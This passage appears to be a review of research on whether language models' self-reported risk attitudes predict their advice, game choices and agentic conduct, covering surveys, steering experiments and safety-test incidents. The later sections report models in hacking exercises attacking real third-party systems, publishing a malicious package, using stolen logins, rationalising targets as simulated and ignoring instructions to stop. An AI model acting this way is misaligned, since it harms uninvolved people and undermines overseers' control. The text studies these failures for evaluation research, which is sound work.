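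The effect on the advice users would receive is small. Fish and colleagues also recorded whether each answer recommended the riskier or the safer option. A model that scored one point higher on the survey's seven-point scale recommended the riskier option about 5 percentage points more often. The models' average survey scores ranged from 2.06 to 3.34, so the predicted difference between the most cautious and the boldest model is about 6 or 7 percentage points. The person's own survey score had no detectable effect on the recommendation, which makes it less likely that the models were simply telling users what they wanted to hear.

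The link between the survey and written advice was also stronger when the models were set to reason more before answering. At the lowest reasoning setting, it was not distinguishable from zero.

### Lotteries as arithmetic problems

The small-stakes lotteries offer a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10 against a sure payment in whole dollars. A model that maximises expected value prefers the 25% gamble to a sure $2 but not to a sure $3. Its switch point is the midpoint, $2.50, which equals the gamble's average value. The 75% gamble works the same way. The 50% gamble ties with a sure $5, and if the model takes the $5, its switch point is $4.50, which is below the average value by 5% of the prize. Averaged over the three lotteries, its score is −0.05 / 3, or −0.017.

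Fourteen of the 29 models scored −0.017, and people's scores varied about ten times as much as the models' scores. Fish and colleagues found that models often treated these questions as maths problems with a correct answer. A test that gives nearly half the models the same score can't rank them by their appetite for risk. Similarly, the Cambridge Gambling Task can't distinguish a model that likes risk from one that maximises its average points.

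The models' answers varied more when the stakes were higher. When a user had to choose between a 1% chance of $10 million and a sure $30,000, Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble, which is worth $100,000 on average. Claude Opus 5 recommended the sure payment because the user would get only one try. Across the large lotteries, the models switched from recommending the gamble to recommending the sure payment at amounts between 5% and 51% below the gamble's average value.

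The large lotteries still didn't predict the advice, so a lack of variation can't be the only problem. Most of the Claude models were relatively bold on the survey but cautious in the lotteries. Fish and colleagues suggest that these models are open to new experiences but careful with money, but the mismatch remained when the comparison used only the survey's financial questions. The lotteries' stated odds may also prompt a model to calculate, or to repeat standard arguments about one-off gambles, while the survey and the dilemmas leave the odds vague.

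This result matters for the betting tasks that researchers borrow from clinics, because the lottery is the measure most like them. It also fits Frey and colleagues' finding that people's questionnaire answers correlated only weakly with their choices on behavioural tasks.

### Models from the same company

Models from one company often share training data and methods, so they are not independent cases. For each company, the table averages its models' published scores on the 30-question survey and the dilemmas from the human experiment. Higher numbers mean more risk.

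| Company | Models | Survey | Written advice | Preferred advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 3 | 3.16 | +0.09 | −1.30 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 2.97 | +0.28 | −0.93 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 2.58 | −0.28 | −1.63 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 2.52 | +0.06 | −1.35 |
| Google | 6 | 2.38 | +0.12 | −1.37 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 2.20 | −0.27 | −1.63 |

Much of the overall pattern comes from the contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI, which made 17 of the 29 models. Subtracting each company's average from its models' scores shows how well the survey distinguishes models made by the same company. With this adjustment, the correlation with preferred advice falls from .53 to .09, so the survey predicted preferred advice almost entirely through differences between companies. The correlation with written advice falls only from .39 to .34, but with so few models, the remaining correlation could still be due to chance.

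A difference between companies may still reflect a real disposition that a company's models share. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's models differ in many ways besides their attitude to risk, and any of these differences could affect both the survey results and the advice.

Fish and colleagues also tested seven models that came out after they had collected their main data. Two of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed the consistency and competence requirements. The other five roughly followed the trend line from the original 29 models. This suggests that the relationship carries over to new versions, but all five came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so guessing each company's usual score might have worked as well as using the survey. A better check would compare the survey's predictions with those guesses, or use models from companies outside the original sample.

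### Separating perceived risk from choice

A model may make a dangerous choice because it accepts the danger or because it doesn't notice it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate these causes by asking for a danger rating from 0 to 100 as well as a decision. They gave six models and 100 people three simulated tasks: steering a drone through wind and obstacles, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and dividing money among three investments.

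Sun and colleagues sorted the decisions into five categories, from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (5). For each player, they then estimated the average decision E(x) at every level of perceived danger x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The player's risk attitude is the area under this curve:

risk attitude = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

Suppose two models both rate a patient's danger at 70, but one recommends immediate treatment and the other lets the patient wait. The first gets the lower, more cautious score. If their danger ratings differed, the method would compare their decisions at equal ratings.

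The table ranks the six models from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (6).

| Model | Patient | Investment | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Five of the six models rank in the same order on all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, is the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match and 0 when there is no agreement. W is about .62 (p ≈ .10) for all six models and 1.00 (p = .017) without Grok 4.

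Leaving out the one model that disagrees will always improve the agreement. Sun and colleagues report the exception openly, but they don't give a general rule that would exclude Grok 4. Grok 4's decisions were the least consistent overall, but Sun and colleagues kept Qwen3 Max, whose danger ratings varied more than Grok 4's in the drone task.

Chance is nevertheless a poor explanation for the other five models ranking in the same order on all three tasks. Three random rankings of five models would match exactly only once in 14,400 times. Being free to drop any one of the six models raises that to at most about once in 2,400. The match is good evidence that something about these five models is stable across the tasks, but it does little to support predicting a new model's behavior from a single task. Anyone who had tested Grok 4 only on patients or investments would have been badly wrong about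 how it handled the drone.

A consistent tendency to give high or low danger ratings, rather than risk attitude, could produce the same ranking of models in all three tasks. Suppose two models always make the same decisions, but one rates a situation 60 when the other rates it 40. When the method compares their decisions at a rating of 60, the first model's situation is milder, so that model appears more willing to take risks.

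The drone task is also weak because players rate the danger after the flight. A reckless pilot who hits several walls may rate the route as dangerous, so the rating partly reflects the player's own choices. The task measures caution by the balance between corrective and forward moves, which may depend on navigation skill. Either problem could have contributed to Grok 4's reversal. Asking for the rating before the flight would remove the first problem.

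### When models describe themselves one way and behave another

Other studies found much less agreement between models' self-reports and their behavior. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) examined 25 models on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They rewrote statements from psychological questionnaires as general advice beginning with "I recommend", and turned each into dilemmas with two possible actions. The models rated their agreement with the statements and, separately, advised users on the dilemmas.

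All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. For this comparison, the researchers used dilemmas where fewer than 70% of people agreed on the better action, because a model might follow a clear social norm regardless of its own tendency.

A model can reject the idea that people should act without thinking and still recommend the quicker option in a close case, so the gap is less contradictory than it sounds. Taubenfeld and colleagues designed the dilemmas so that both actions were plausible, so a model that recommends the impulsive one 55% of the time isn't necessarily impulsive. They also instructed the models to choose one action in no more than two sentences. Without that instruction, most models often said that both options were possible, so the test doesn't show how often a model would give impulsive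 advice when it isn't told to choose.

The rankings are stronger evidence against the questionnaires. Models that reported more of a trait often did not show more of it in their advice, and including the dilemmas on which people agreed weakened the relationship further. Taubenfeld and colleagues conclude that self-reports lack the power to predict concrete behaviour. *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026), a later summary on Google's research website, refers only to "potential limitations" of self-reports.

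#### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* Scores correlated across the questionnaires roughly as they do in people. For example, sexism scores correlated with racism scores at .47, and support for fairness correlated with hostile sexism at −.37.

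The researchers then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to black and white users, and advise people on moral dilemmas. Questionnaire scores correlated weakly or negatively with these behaviours. Within several model families, larger models had lower racism scores but favoured white users more strongly when recommending neighbourhoods.

Training could produce this combination. A model that has learned to reject openly prejudiced statements will score low on both the sexism and racism questionnaires, so their scores will agree, but the same training may have little effect on the adjectives it uses in a letter. Jung and colleagues also suggest that direct questions about sensitive subjects can trigger safeguards that ordinary writing tasks do not. Agreement between two questionnaires is therefore weak evidence of what either measures, as Campbell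 and Fiske's definition of validity suggests.

Some of the mismatch may come from the measures. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items. The scoring of the letters is also flawed, because its list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about Kelly's work and her colleagues therefore scores as more stereotypically female than an otherwise identical letter about Joseph's work and his colleagues. This flaw adds noise to the sexism comparison, but it can't explain the results for racism or morality.

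#### A questionnaire written for language models

The questionnaires might fail because they describe human traits that models lack. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 questions about typical model behaviour, such as refusing too often or adding unnecessary disclaimers. The answers were highly reliable, but their correlation with human ratings of the models' responses averaged only .09 across five traits. Verbosity was a partial exception, at .40. Neither unreliable answers nor borrowed human traits can therefore fully explain the gap between self-reports and behaviour.

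Contreras also found that, on one trait, self-reports correlated at .53 with language-model judges' ratings but at only .18 with human ratings. This is reason for caution about other studies that use such judges. In Fish and colleagues' study, three judge models ranked the written advice almost identically, but the main judge's verdict exactly matched a person's only 66% of the time, compared with 39% by chance.

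### Can these findings fit together?

Fish and colleagues found that models' self-descriptions predict the advice they give, while Taubenfeld and colleagues found that they mostly do not. The survey questions may explain part of the difference. Most people would consider it better to think before acting and to reject prejudice, and models probably learn these preferred answers in training. Whether one would enjoy skydiving has no such obvious answer, so models may differ more on a risk survey.

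The samples and methods also differ. Fish and colleagues excluded inconsistent models and let the rest reason and answer at length. Taubenfeld and colleagues included many small models and limited every answer to two sentences. Since the risk survey worked better when models reasoned more, these differences could explain some of the disagreement. Giving both questionnaires to the same models, and scoring the same advice by both methods, would show how much they explain.

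The range of companies may also matter. Contreras tested 25 models from 17 developers, which are closer to independent cases than the risk study's 29 models from six companies. If self-reports differ mainly between companies, we would expect the weaker result found in the more varied sample, although the two studies also measured different traits.

These studies also judged success by different outcomes. Fish's and Taubenfeld's groups measured advice, Sun and colleagues measured choices in simulations, and Jung and colleagues looked mainly for bias in the models' output. Advice matters in its own right when people follow it, but recommending a bold career change differs from taking a risk while operating a computer. None of the four studies tested whether a model that gives riskier advice also takes riskier actions as an agent.

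A link between self-report and behaviour can also depend on whether the model can see its earlier answers. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that stable self-reported personality traits did not consistently predict behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) then replaced broad personality questions with questions about what a model intended to do in a particular task. They varied the prompts and settings of 11 models and checked whether each model's answers and behaviour changed together.

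When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions correlated at .22 with risk-taking in a card game and at .47 with going along with other people's opinions. Broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. Asking a model to evaluate a behaviour tended to make it behave that way, so the questions themselves produced some of the correlation between intentions and behaviour. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, stated intentions no longer correlated with going along with others. A tester who wants to predict how a model will behave with future users therefore needs to ask the questions in one conversation and observe the behaviour in another.

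## What changing a model's internal state shows

If a single appetite for risk influenced a model's bets, questionnaire answers and advice, raising it should shift all three. Comparing different models gives only weak evidence of such a shared cause, because models differ in many ways at once. Psychologists have the same problem with people, since they can rarely change one trait without changing others. Researchers can edit the internals of an open-weight language model, so they can make one change and see which scores shift.

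### How steering works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every piece of the text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which it passes on to the next layer. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations as the model runs. Researchers often find a direction by recording activations in two contrasting situations, such as after an instruction to take risks and after an instruction to be careful, and subtracting the average activations in one from the average in the other.

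Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control Over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used this method to study why models' self-reports often fail to match their behaviour. At each of several middle layers, they changed the activations h as follows:

h′ = h + α · σ · v

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1. σ is how much the model's activations normally vary along v, and α is the dose. A direction's effect is the difference between the scores at a positive dose and at an equal negative dose. Even a random direction shifts the scores a little, so the researchers counted an effect only if it clearly exceeded the effects of eight random directions.

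### Self-descriptions and choices move separately

The experiment covered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two tasks. In the Columbia Card Task, the model saw how many of 32 cards were losing cards and how much it could win or lose, then chose how many cards to turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, it chose in advance how many times to pump. The score for both tasks was the log-odds of a high answer, calculated from the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer:

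score = log P(more than half the maximum) − log P(half the maximum or less)

The models also answered two questionnaires, one about broad personality traits, with no mention of risk, and one about how likely the respondent would be to do each of 30 risky things.

Kocielnik and colleagues built risk directions in nine ways, which fall into four groups. The table shows each group's median effect, measured in standard deviations of the random directions' effects. An effect had to exceed about 3.5 standard deviations to count.

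| Source of the direction | Example | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | An order to turn over as many cards as possible | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | Rounds where it would turn over many cards, compared with few | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | Someone who seeks thrills and adventure | 0.7 | 6.6 |
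| Broad personality profiles | Someone outgoing, careless and calm | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions from the two kinds of description changed how the models described themselves but not how they played. They had no effect that counted on play in any of 40 combinations of method, model and task, but they had one on questionnaire answers in 31 of 40. Directions from the models' own choices changed how the models played but not how they described themselves.

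Weak steering does not seem to explain this. Raising the steering dose up to eightfold did not make the descriptions reliably affect behaviour. Putting the same texts into ordinary prompts typically moved the models about 11 times as much as steering at the standard dose. Even then, behaviour accounted for a median of only 15% of the combined shift in behaviour and self-report for the descriptions, compared with 51% for the task instructions.

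The directions from the models' own choices had a large effect on behaviour in the task they came from, but kept only 7% of that effect on the other task. For example, moving from the negative to the positive dose of one direction built from balloon choices raised the odds of a high number of pumps about fivefold, but raised the odds of turning over many cards by only about 3%. In both tasks, the model gives a single number in advance, so a difference in answer format is unlikely to explain the gap.

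These directions may not represent an appetite for risk even within one task. The researchers built the card direction by comparing rounds in which the model chose many cards with rounds in which it chose few. Those rounds also differed in the number of losing cards and the amounts at stake, so the direction could partly represent how favourable a round looks. If so, adding it would make the model behave as if the odds were better rather than make it accept worse odds. That would also explain why the direction hardly affects balloon pumping.

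### How much comes from surface cues?

Task instructions moved both behaviour and self-report, so they seemed the best candidate for a shared disposition. But an order to take risks by turning over many cards is also an order to choose a large number. To separate risk from quantity, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 more directions from surface features such as quantity, task wording and questionnaire format. One contrasted "always turn over many cards" with "always turn over few cards". Neither instruction mentioned risk, but this direction moved behaviour on the card task about one and a half times as far as the direction built from the order to take maximum risks.

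They then removed from each risk direction whatever it shared with the surface directions. In a simplified two-number example, if the risk direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the surface direction is (1, 0), removing the shared part leaves (0, 0.8). The question is how much of the effect remains after this removal.

The task instructions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%). The remaining effect was no longer clearly larger than that of random directions. The models' own choices kept 74% of theirs. On the questionnaires, the directions that had an effect kept about 65% of it.

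The control may be too strict. Turning over more cards is riskier in this game, so removing the idea of a large quantity could remove part of the behaviour the researchers wanted to study. Still, a tester who sees a model turn over many cards can't tell whether it accepts the risk or tends to give large numbers.

### Making a model report caution while taking risks

Kocielnik and colleagues combined a direction that mainly affects behaviour with one that mainly affects self-report, sometimes reversing the self-report direction. When both pointed towards risk or both towards caution, behaviour and self-report moved together in 91% of cases. When the two pointed in opposite directions, behaviour and self-report moved apart in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

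Deliberately editing a model's activations can therefore make it describe itself as more cautious while it takes more risk. At least in these four models, a reassuring change in questionnaire answers is weak evidence of a change in behaviour. The result does not show that ordinary training produces models with this mismatch.

### A more favourable result

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, found directions that affected several measures of risk. They had Gemma-2-9B choose between two gambles, each with its own chances of paying $0, $50 or $100. The chosen gamble stayed for the next round and faced a new random one, for 3,000 choices in total. The method assumes that the model chooses a new gamble z′ over the current gamble z with probability:

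P(choose z′) = π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

The function π describes how strongly the model favours each gamble. If π is three times as high for one gamble as for another, the model chooses the first 75% of the time. Over many rounds, the model chooses gambles with a high π more often, so the frequencies of its choices show its preferences. The researchers then found the direction in the activations that best predicted these preferences.

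Steering the model with this direction changed how often it chose a gamble over a sure amount, how dangerous it rated 150 activities such as bungee jumping, and how it completed sentences about those activities. When steered towards risk, the model more often used phrases such as "slightly risky". Directions built from lists of words about risk and safety had little effect on the gambles, which fits the finding that descriptions rarely change behaviour.

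Zhu and colleagues chose the most effective layer separately for each measure. They used layer 39 for the gambles, layer 8 for the danger ratings and the last layer for the sentences, and fitted a different direction at each layer. The experiment therefore shows that one procedure can produce directions for several measures, but not that a single internal change affects all of them.

Asking the model how much it would pay for each gamble, a second way of measuring the same preference, also produced a direction that affected its choices. The two directions were similar near the end of the model (a correlation of .64 at layer 41), almost unrelated at layer 10 (.04), and opposed at layer 1 (−.63). If both captured the same preference throughout the model, we would expect them to agree at every layer.

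The gambles also differed in expected value, so the map mixes a preference for risk with a preference for more money. The danger ratings measure the model's assessment of an activity's risk, not its stated willingness to do it. The results therefore don't contradict the gap that Kocielnik and colleagues found between self-report and behaviour.

### Reading and changing bets

Lee and colleagues examined the internal activations of two models from their slot-machine experiments, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a type of instruction. The dictionaries had 131,072 features for Gemma and 32,768 for LLaMA.

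A readout is a formula that predicts behaviour from these features. The researchers selected 200 features for each readout and tested it on games that were not used to fit it, after removing the effects of the model's balance and the round number. They did this for the slot machine, the investment game and a new roulette-like game called the mystery wheel.

The most predictable behaviour depended on the game. On the slot machine, it was the share of the balance bet, though by a narrow margin in LLaMA. On the mystery wheel, it was loss chasing. In the investment game, it was the share bet for Gemma and bets of at least half the balance for LLaMA. The readouts of these behaviours explained between 11% and 31% of the variation, too little to predict individual bets accurately.

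The models also differed in how much they used the same features across games. In Gemma, any two games had in common 56% to 68% of the 200 features selected for each to predict the proportion bet, compared with only 5.5% to 14% in LLaMA. Even in Gemma, a readout trained on one game predicted behaviour in another worse than guessing the average.

#### Prediction without control

A readout can predict a model's bet from information that doesn't cause the bet. When Lee and colleagues steered the models along the readout direction, the bets hardly changed. They then built a second direction by comparing rounds where the bet was unusually large for the balance and round number with rounds where it was unusually small. Adding this direction to the activations raised bets in both models, and removing it lowered the average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of the balance in Gemma and from 21.1% to 15.9% in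 LLaMA.

The readout may have failed because it used sparse features. When the researchers predicted the same behaviour directly from Gemma's activations, shifting the activations along the resulting direction did change the model's bets. A monitoring tool based on sparse features could therefore give useful warnings without showing developers what to change.

#### The same push can raise one risk and lower another

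The researchers also tested in Gemma whether a direction from one game affected the others. The table shows each effect as a multiple of the standard deviation of the random directions' effects. These figures are rough because each comparison used only three random directions.

| Direction towards | Slot machine: share bet | Investment game: risky choices | Mystery wheel: spins |
|---|---|---|---|
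| Larger slot-machine bets | +6.0 | −2.2 | +3.4 |
| Riskier investment choices | −2.9 | +3.3 | +0.3 |
| More wheel spins | +4.2 | +3.0 | +0.3 |

A fourth direction, intended to capture what the three had in common, lowered slot-machine bets and raised risky investment choices. Lee and colleagues had predicted the sign of each effect from the angles between the directions. Seven of the ten main predictions were correct, one fewer than the target they had set in advance. The three failures all involved the mystery wheel, which the model already spun in 82% of rounds, so the rate had little room to rise.

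The successful predictions show that the games share some internal structure, but they don't show that Gemma has a single appetite for risk. The direction that made Gemma bet more on the slot machine also made it choose risky investments less often. Gemma may partly trade off how much it stakes against how risky a gamble it takes, perhaps by staking less on riskier gambles. A tester who used only one of these games could conclude that the same internal change made the model bolder or more cautious, depending on the game.

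### Is there a single risk disposition?

In these small models, the evidence counts against a single internal setting that controls both risky choices and self-descriptions. The most persuasive evidence is that directions either fail to carry over between similar tasks or carry over with the opposite effect. The angles between directions are less informative. Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions affecting behaviour were nearly at right angles to those affecting self-report, but they also cite a search that found hundreds of nearly perpendicular directions for the same behaviour. Separate directions can therefore lead to the same disposition.

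Steering can also miss a disposition that exists. It adds the same numbers to a model's internal state in every situation, so it tests only whether a fixed direction controls the behaviour. A model might combine its goal, the odds and the possible harm in a way that no single direction captures. The card and balloon scores also come from one answer each, so they are weak evidence of how a model behaves over a long task. In the balloon task, the scored answers received only about 4% of the models' total probability, because the models rarely replied with a bare number.

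Training may strengthen the link between choices and self-descriptions. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Larger commercial models might also have a more unified attitude to risk. Outside researchers generally can't steer these models because they can't access the activations, but the companies that make the models could run the same tests.

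### What changes when a model infers a new rule

Zeng and Wang also examined how models represent the rule in their reversal task, where the correct answers for all four nonsense words change together.

We can represent each word under each rule as a point in activation space. Changing the rule moves all four points. If they move in roughly the same direction, the model has a general representation of which rule applies, separate from the individual words. If they move in different directions, we can infer less about the other answers from a change in one.

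The movements were closer to parallel in sessions where the models inferred the reversal. To check whether the representation was general, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise the current rule from the activations for two of the words, then tested it on the other two. It was right 85% of the time in sessions where the models had inferred the reversal and 75% in the rest. The models represented the words almost perfectly in both kinds of session, so failing to recognise the words does not explain the difference.

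Zeng and Wang then trained the models further, which alters them permanently instead of adding a direction while they run. Training on example sequences from the task raised the share of sessions with successful inference from 16.2% to 76.1%. Training the models only to make their representations more regular, not to predict the sequences, raised the share to 43.2%. This second method worked well in the middle and higher layers but had little effect in the lower ones.

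The second result suggests that the regular arrangement helps cause successful inference. The evidence is not conclusive, because grouping the activations by rule, response and outcome during training may also have taught the models which distinctions matter in this task.

Both kinds of training produced gains, which fits the earlier evidence from model size that slow reversal is partly due to limited capability. A model whose original training included many such games could therefore look flexible on this test and still be slow to abandon a failing plan elsewhere.

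## How agents behave in realistic settings

A safety test should predict what an agent does in realistic situations. For example, an agent may be hours into a task when its planned approach is blocked. It could try another approach, but that would involve using systems that may belong to someone else. Nobody has told the agent who owns the systems or listed its options, and any harm would affect other people. The Iowa Gambling Task offers four choices and harms nobody, so researchers need evidence that scores on it are related to behavior in such situations.

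### Answering questions and taking actions

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise a common kind of safety test in which the tester describes a situation in a short text and asks the model what it would do, or which action is right. A tester who treats the answers as signs of a broad tendency must assume that they carry over to the same model inside a harness, and that behaviour in some situations carries over to others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first assumption because they think researchers have neglected it.

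They describe four differences between a model answering questions and an agent at work:

- **Inputs.** A question states the facts that matter and little else. In their example, it tells a model that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself. A real agent would have to notice the replacement in an email, among lunch plans, gossip about a rival laboratory and a fire safety policy.
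- **Actions.** A question usually offers a few ready-made answers. An agent builds its own course of action from small steps, many of which look harmless separately.
- **Feedback.** An answer usually ends the test, while an agent sees the result of each step and adapts.
- **Processing.** The harness prompts the agent to plan and stores its memories, so earlier steps influence later ones.

The best evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite comes from studies that compared the same models as chatbots and as agents. In one, models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents. In another, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. Other evidence they cite is less relevant because it concerns ability. For example, one harness raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, but we can't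 infer from this whether the harness would make a model take more risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is preliminary.

A test can differ from the real situation and still be useful if the two share the features that drive behaviour. Voudouris and colleagues made this argument about harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. For example, a questionnaire about extraversion looks nothing like a party but may predict who talks to strangers at one.

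### How much of this applies to card games?

The criticism can also apply to interactive games. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young count the MACHIAVELLI benchmark as a questionnaire, although it consists of text adventures in which the model picks numbered options. The Iowa Gambling Task resembles an agent's work more closely in some respects than in others.

| | Iowa Gambling Task | Agent at work |
|---|---|---|
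| Inputs | The player must infer which decks lose, but sees every win and penalty immediately | Important facts may be scattered, ambiguous or missing |
| Actions | Four decks, with no option to stop | Any sequence of steps the tools allow, often including stopping or asking |
| Feedback | Up to 100 results, which change what the player knows | Results that also change the situation and open new options |
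| Processing | Depends on the harness | Depends on the harness |

The objection about feedback is much weaker here because learning from results is the point of the game, but the objection about processing still applies fully. The experiments by Ho and colleagues showed that a model's score in one harness may not predict its score on the same game in another, let alone its behavior at work.

The card game differs most from realistic settings in the actions available and their consequences. A player can lose only its own play money. A model whose only goal is to complete its task would learn to choose the profitable decks, but it would also have a reason to go through someone else's systems when its own route is blocked. A high net score is therefore weak evidence that a model would act safely in realistic settings.

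### Conduct that Anthropic judged reckless

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests of hacking skill. Each model had to find hidden data by breaking into a fictional target. The prompts did not say which systems were in scope. They said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

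Claude Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident by publishing a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into an outside company's system and stopped after identifying the company as real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system after its own target became unreachable and its attempts to abandon the task failed.

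In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to think their targets were part of a simulation. In September it revised this view and named two problems with the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

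### Belief or disposition?

A model that reasonably believes nobody can be hurt is not reckless, even if its actions look alarming. Researchers therefore have to separate how much risk a model perceives from what it chooses to do. Sun and colleagues tried to do this with danger ratings. Anthropic went back to chosen points in the transcripts, edited what the model had seen, and let it continue, which is close to the method Voudouris and colleagues recommend for measuring a disposition.

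| Model | What it said about the target | What stopped or reduced the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It was simulated | A blunt statement that the system was on the public internet |
| Research model | It belonged to a replica of the internet | A statement, inserted into its reasoning, that the situation was real |
| Opus 4.7 | It was real but part of the exercise | A notice or instruction that access was not permitted |

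The three models did similar things for different reasons. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. Adding a record of the company's long history made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access lowered the rate to about 23%, and a direct instruction lowered it to zero. Its conduct depended on believing it had permission. It was reckless in not checking that belief, which it questioned in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

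The research model persisted partly because of the test's design. The original set-up, like the Iowa Gambling Task, gave no option to quit without penalty. When Anthropic added an instruction allowing this, the model abandoned the task every time within four turns of losing its target.

An honest mistake is a weaker explanation for Mythos 5's behavior. Adding evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. With or without that evidence, it took actions outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time. After the blunt statement, it dropped its original plan, but in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated place to do the same thing. A cautious agent would have stopped to check before it was certain, because even a modest chance of seriously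 harming strangers is a reason to do so.

Mythos 5's stated belief was also suspect. When Anthropic showed each result from the incident to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model reached that judgment in its reasoning about 1% of the time. Part of this gap arises because the copies were asked directly, while the model often didn't consider the question during the incident. But the model described the results as simulated 72% of the time, so its context had evidently changed how it interpreted them. If a model tends to form whatever belief allows it to continue, that tendency is itself a disposition, and a tester can't excuse the conduct as a simple error.

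Anthropic also found that the model's tendency to continue what it was doing could override an instruction. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Tests of rigidity could easily miss this. During the incident, the model was inflexible only about its plan. It tried one method after another to get the account it needed, and a card-sorting test would reward that kind of flexibility.

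The replays start from transcripts that already contain questionable steps, so a model may partly be continuing a pattern. The incidents are also weak evidence of how often such conduct occurs, because Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts for problems. The company considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to conduct a cyberattack and additional safeguards are active.

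### The same model, asked and acting

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected with the test.

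Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, used this case to compare the model's answers with its actions. They inserted up to 16 clarifications into the summary of earlier work that the model would continue from, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue the task in a simulation.

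With more clarifications, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

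This supports the argument about questionnaires better than most comparisons between chatbots and agents, because the same model had the same information in both conditions. However, the size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

#### A low rate can mean two things

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party and, when it did not try, why.

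| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
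| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so it might do worse where the attack is easier. Realistic tests can therefore mix disposition with capability, as the net score does.

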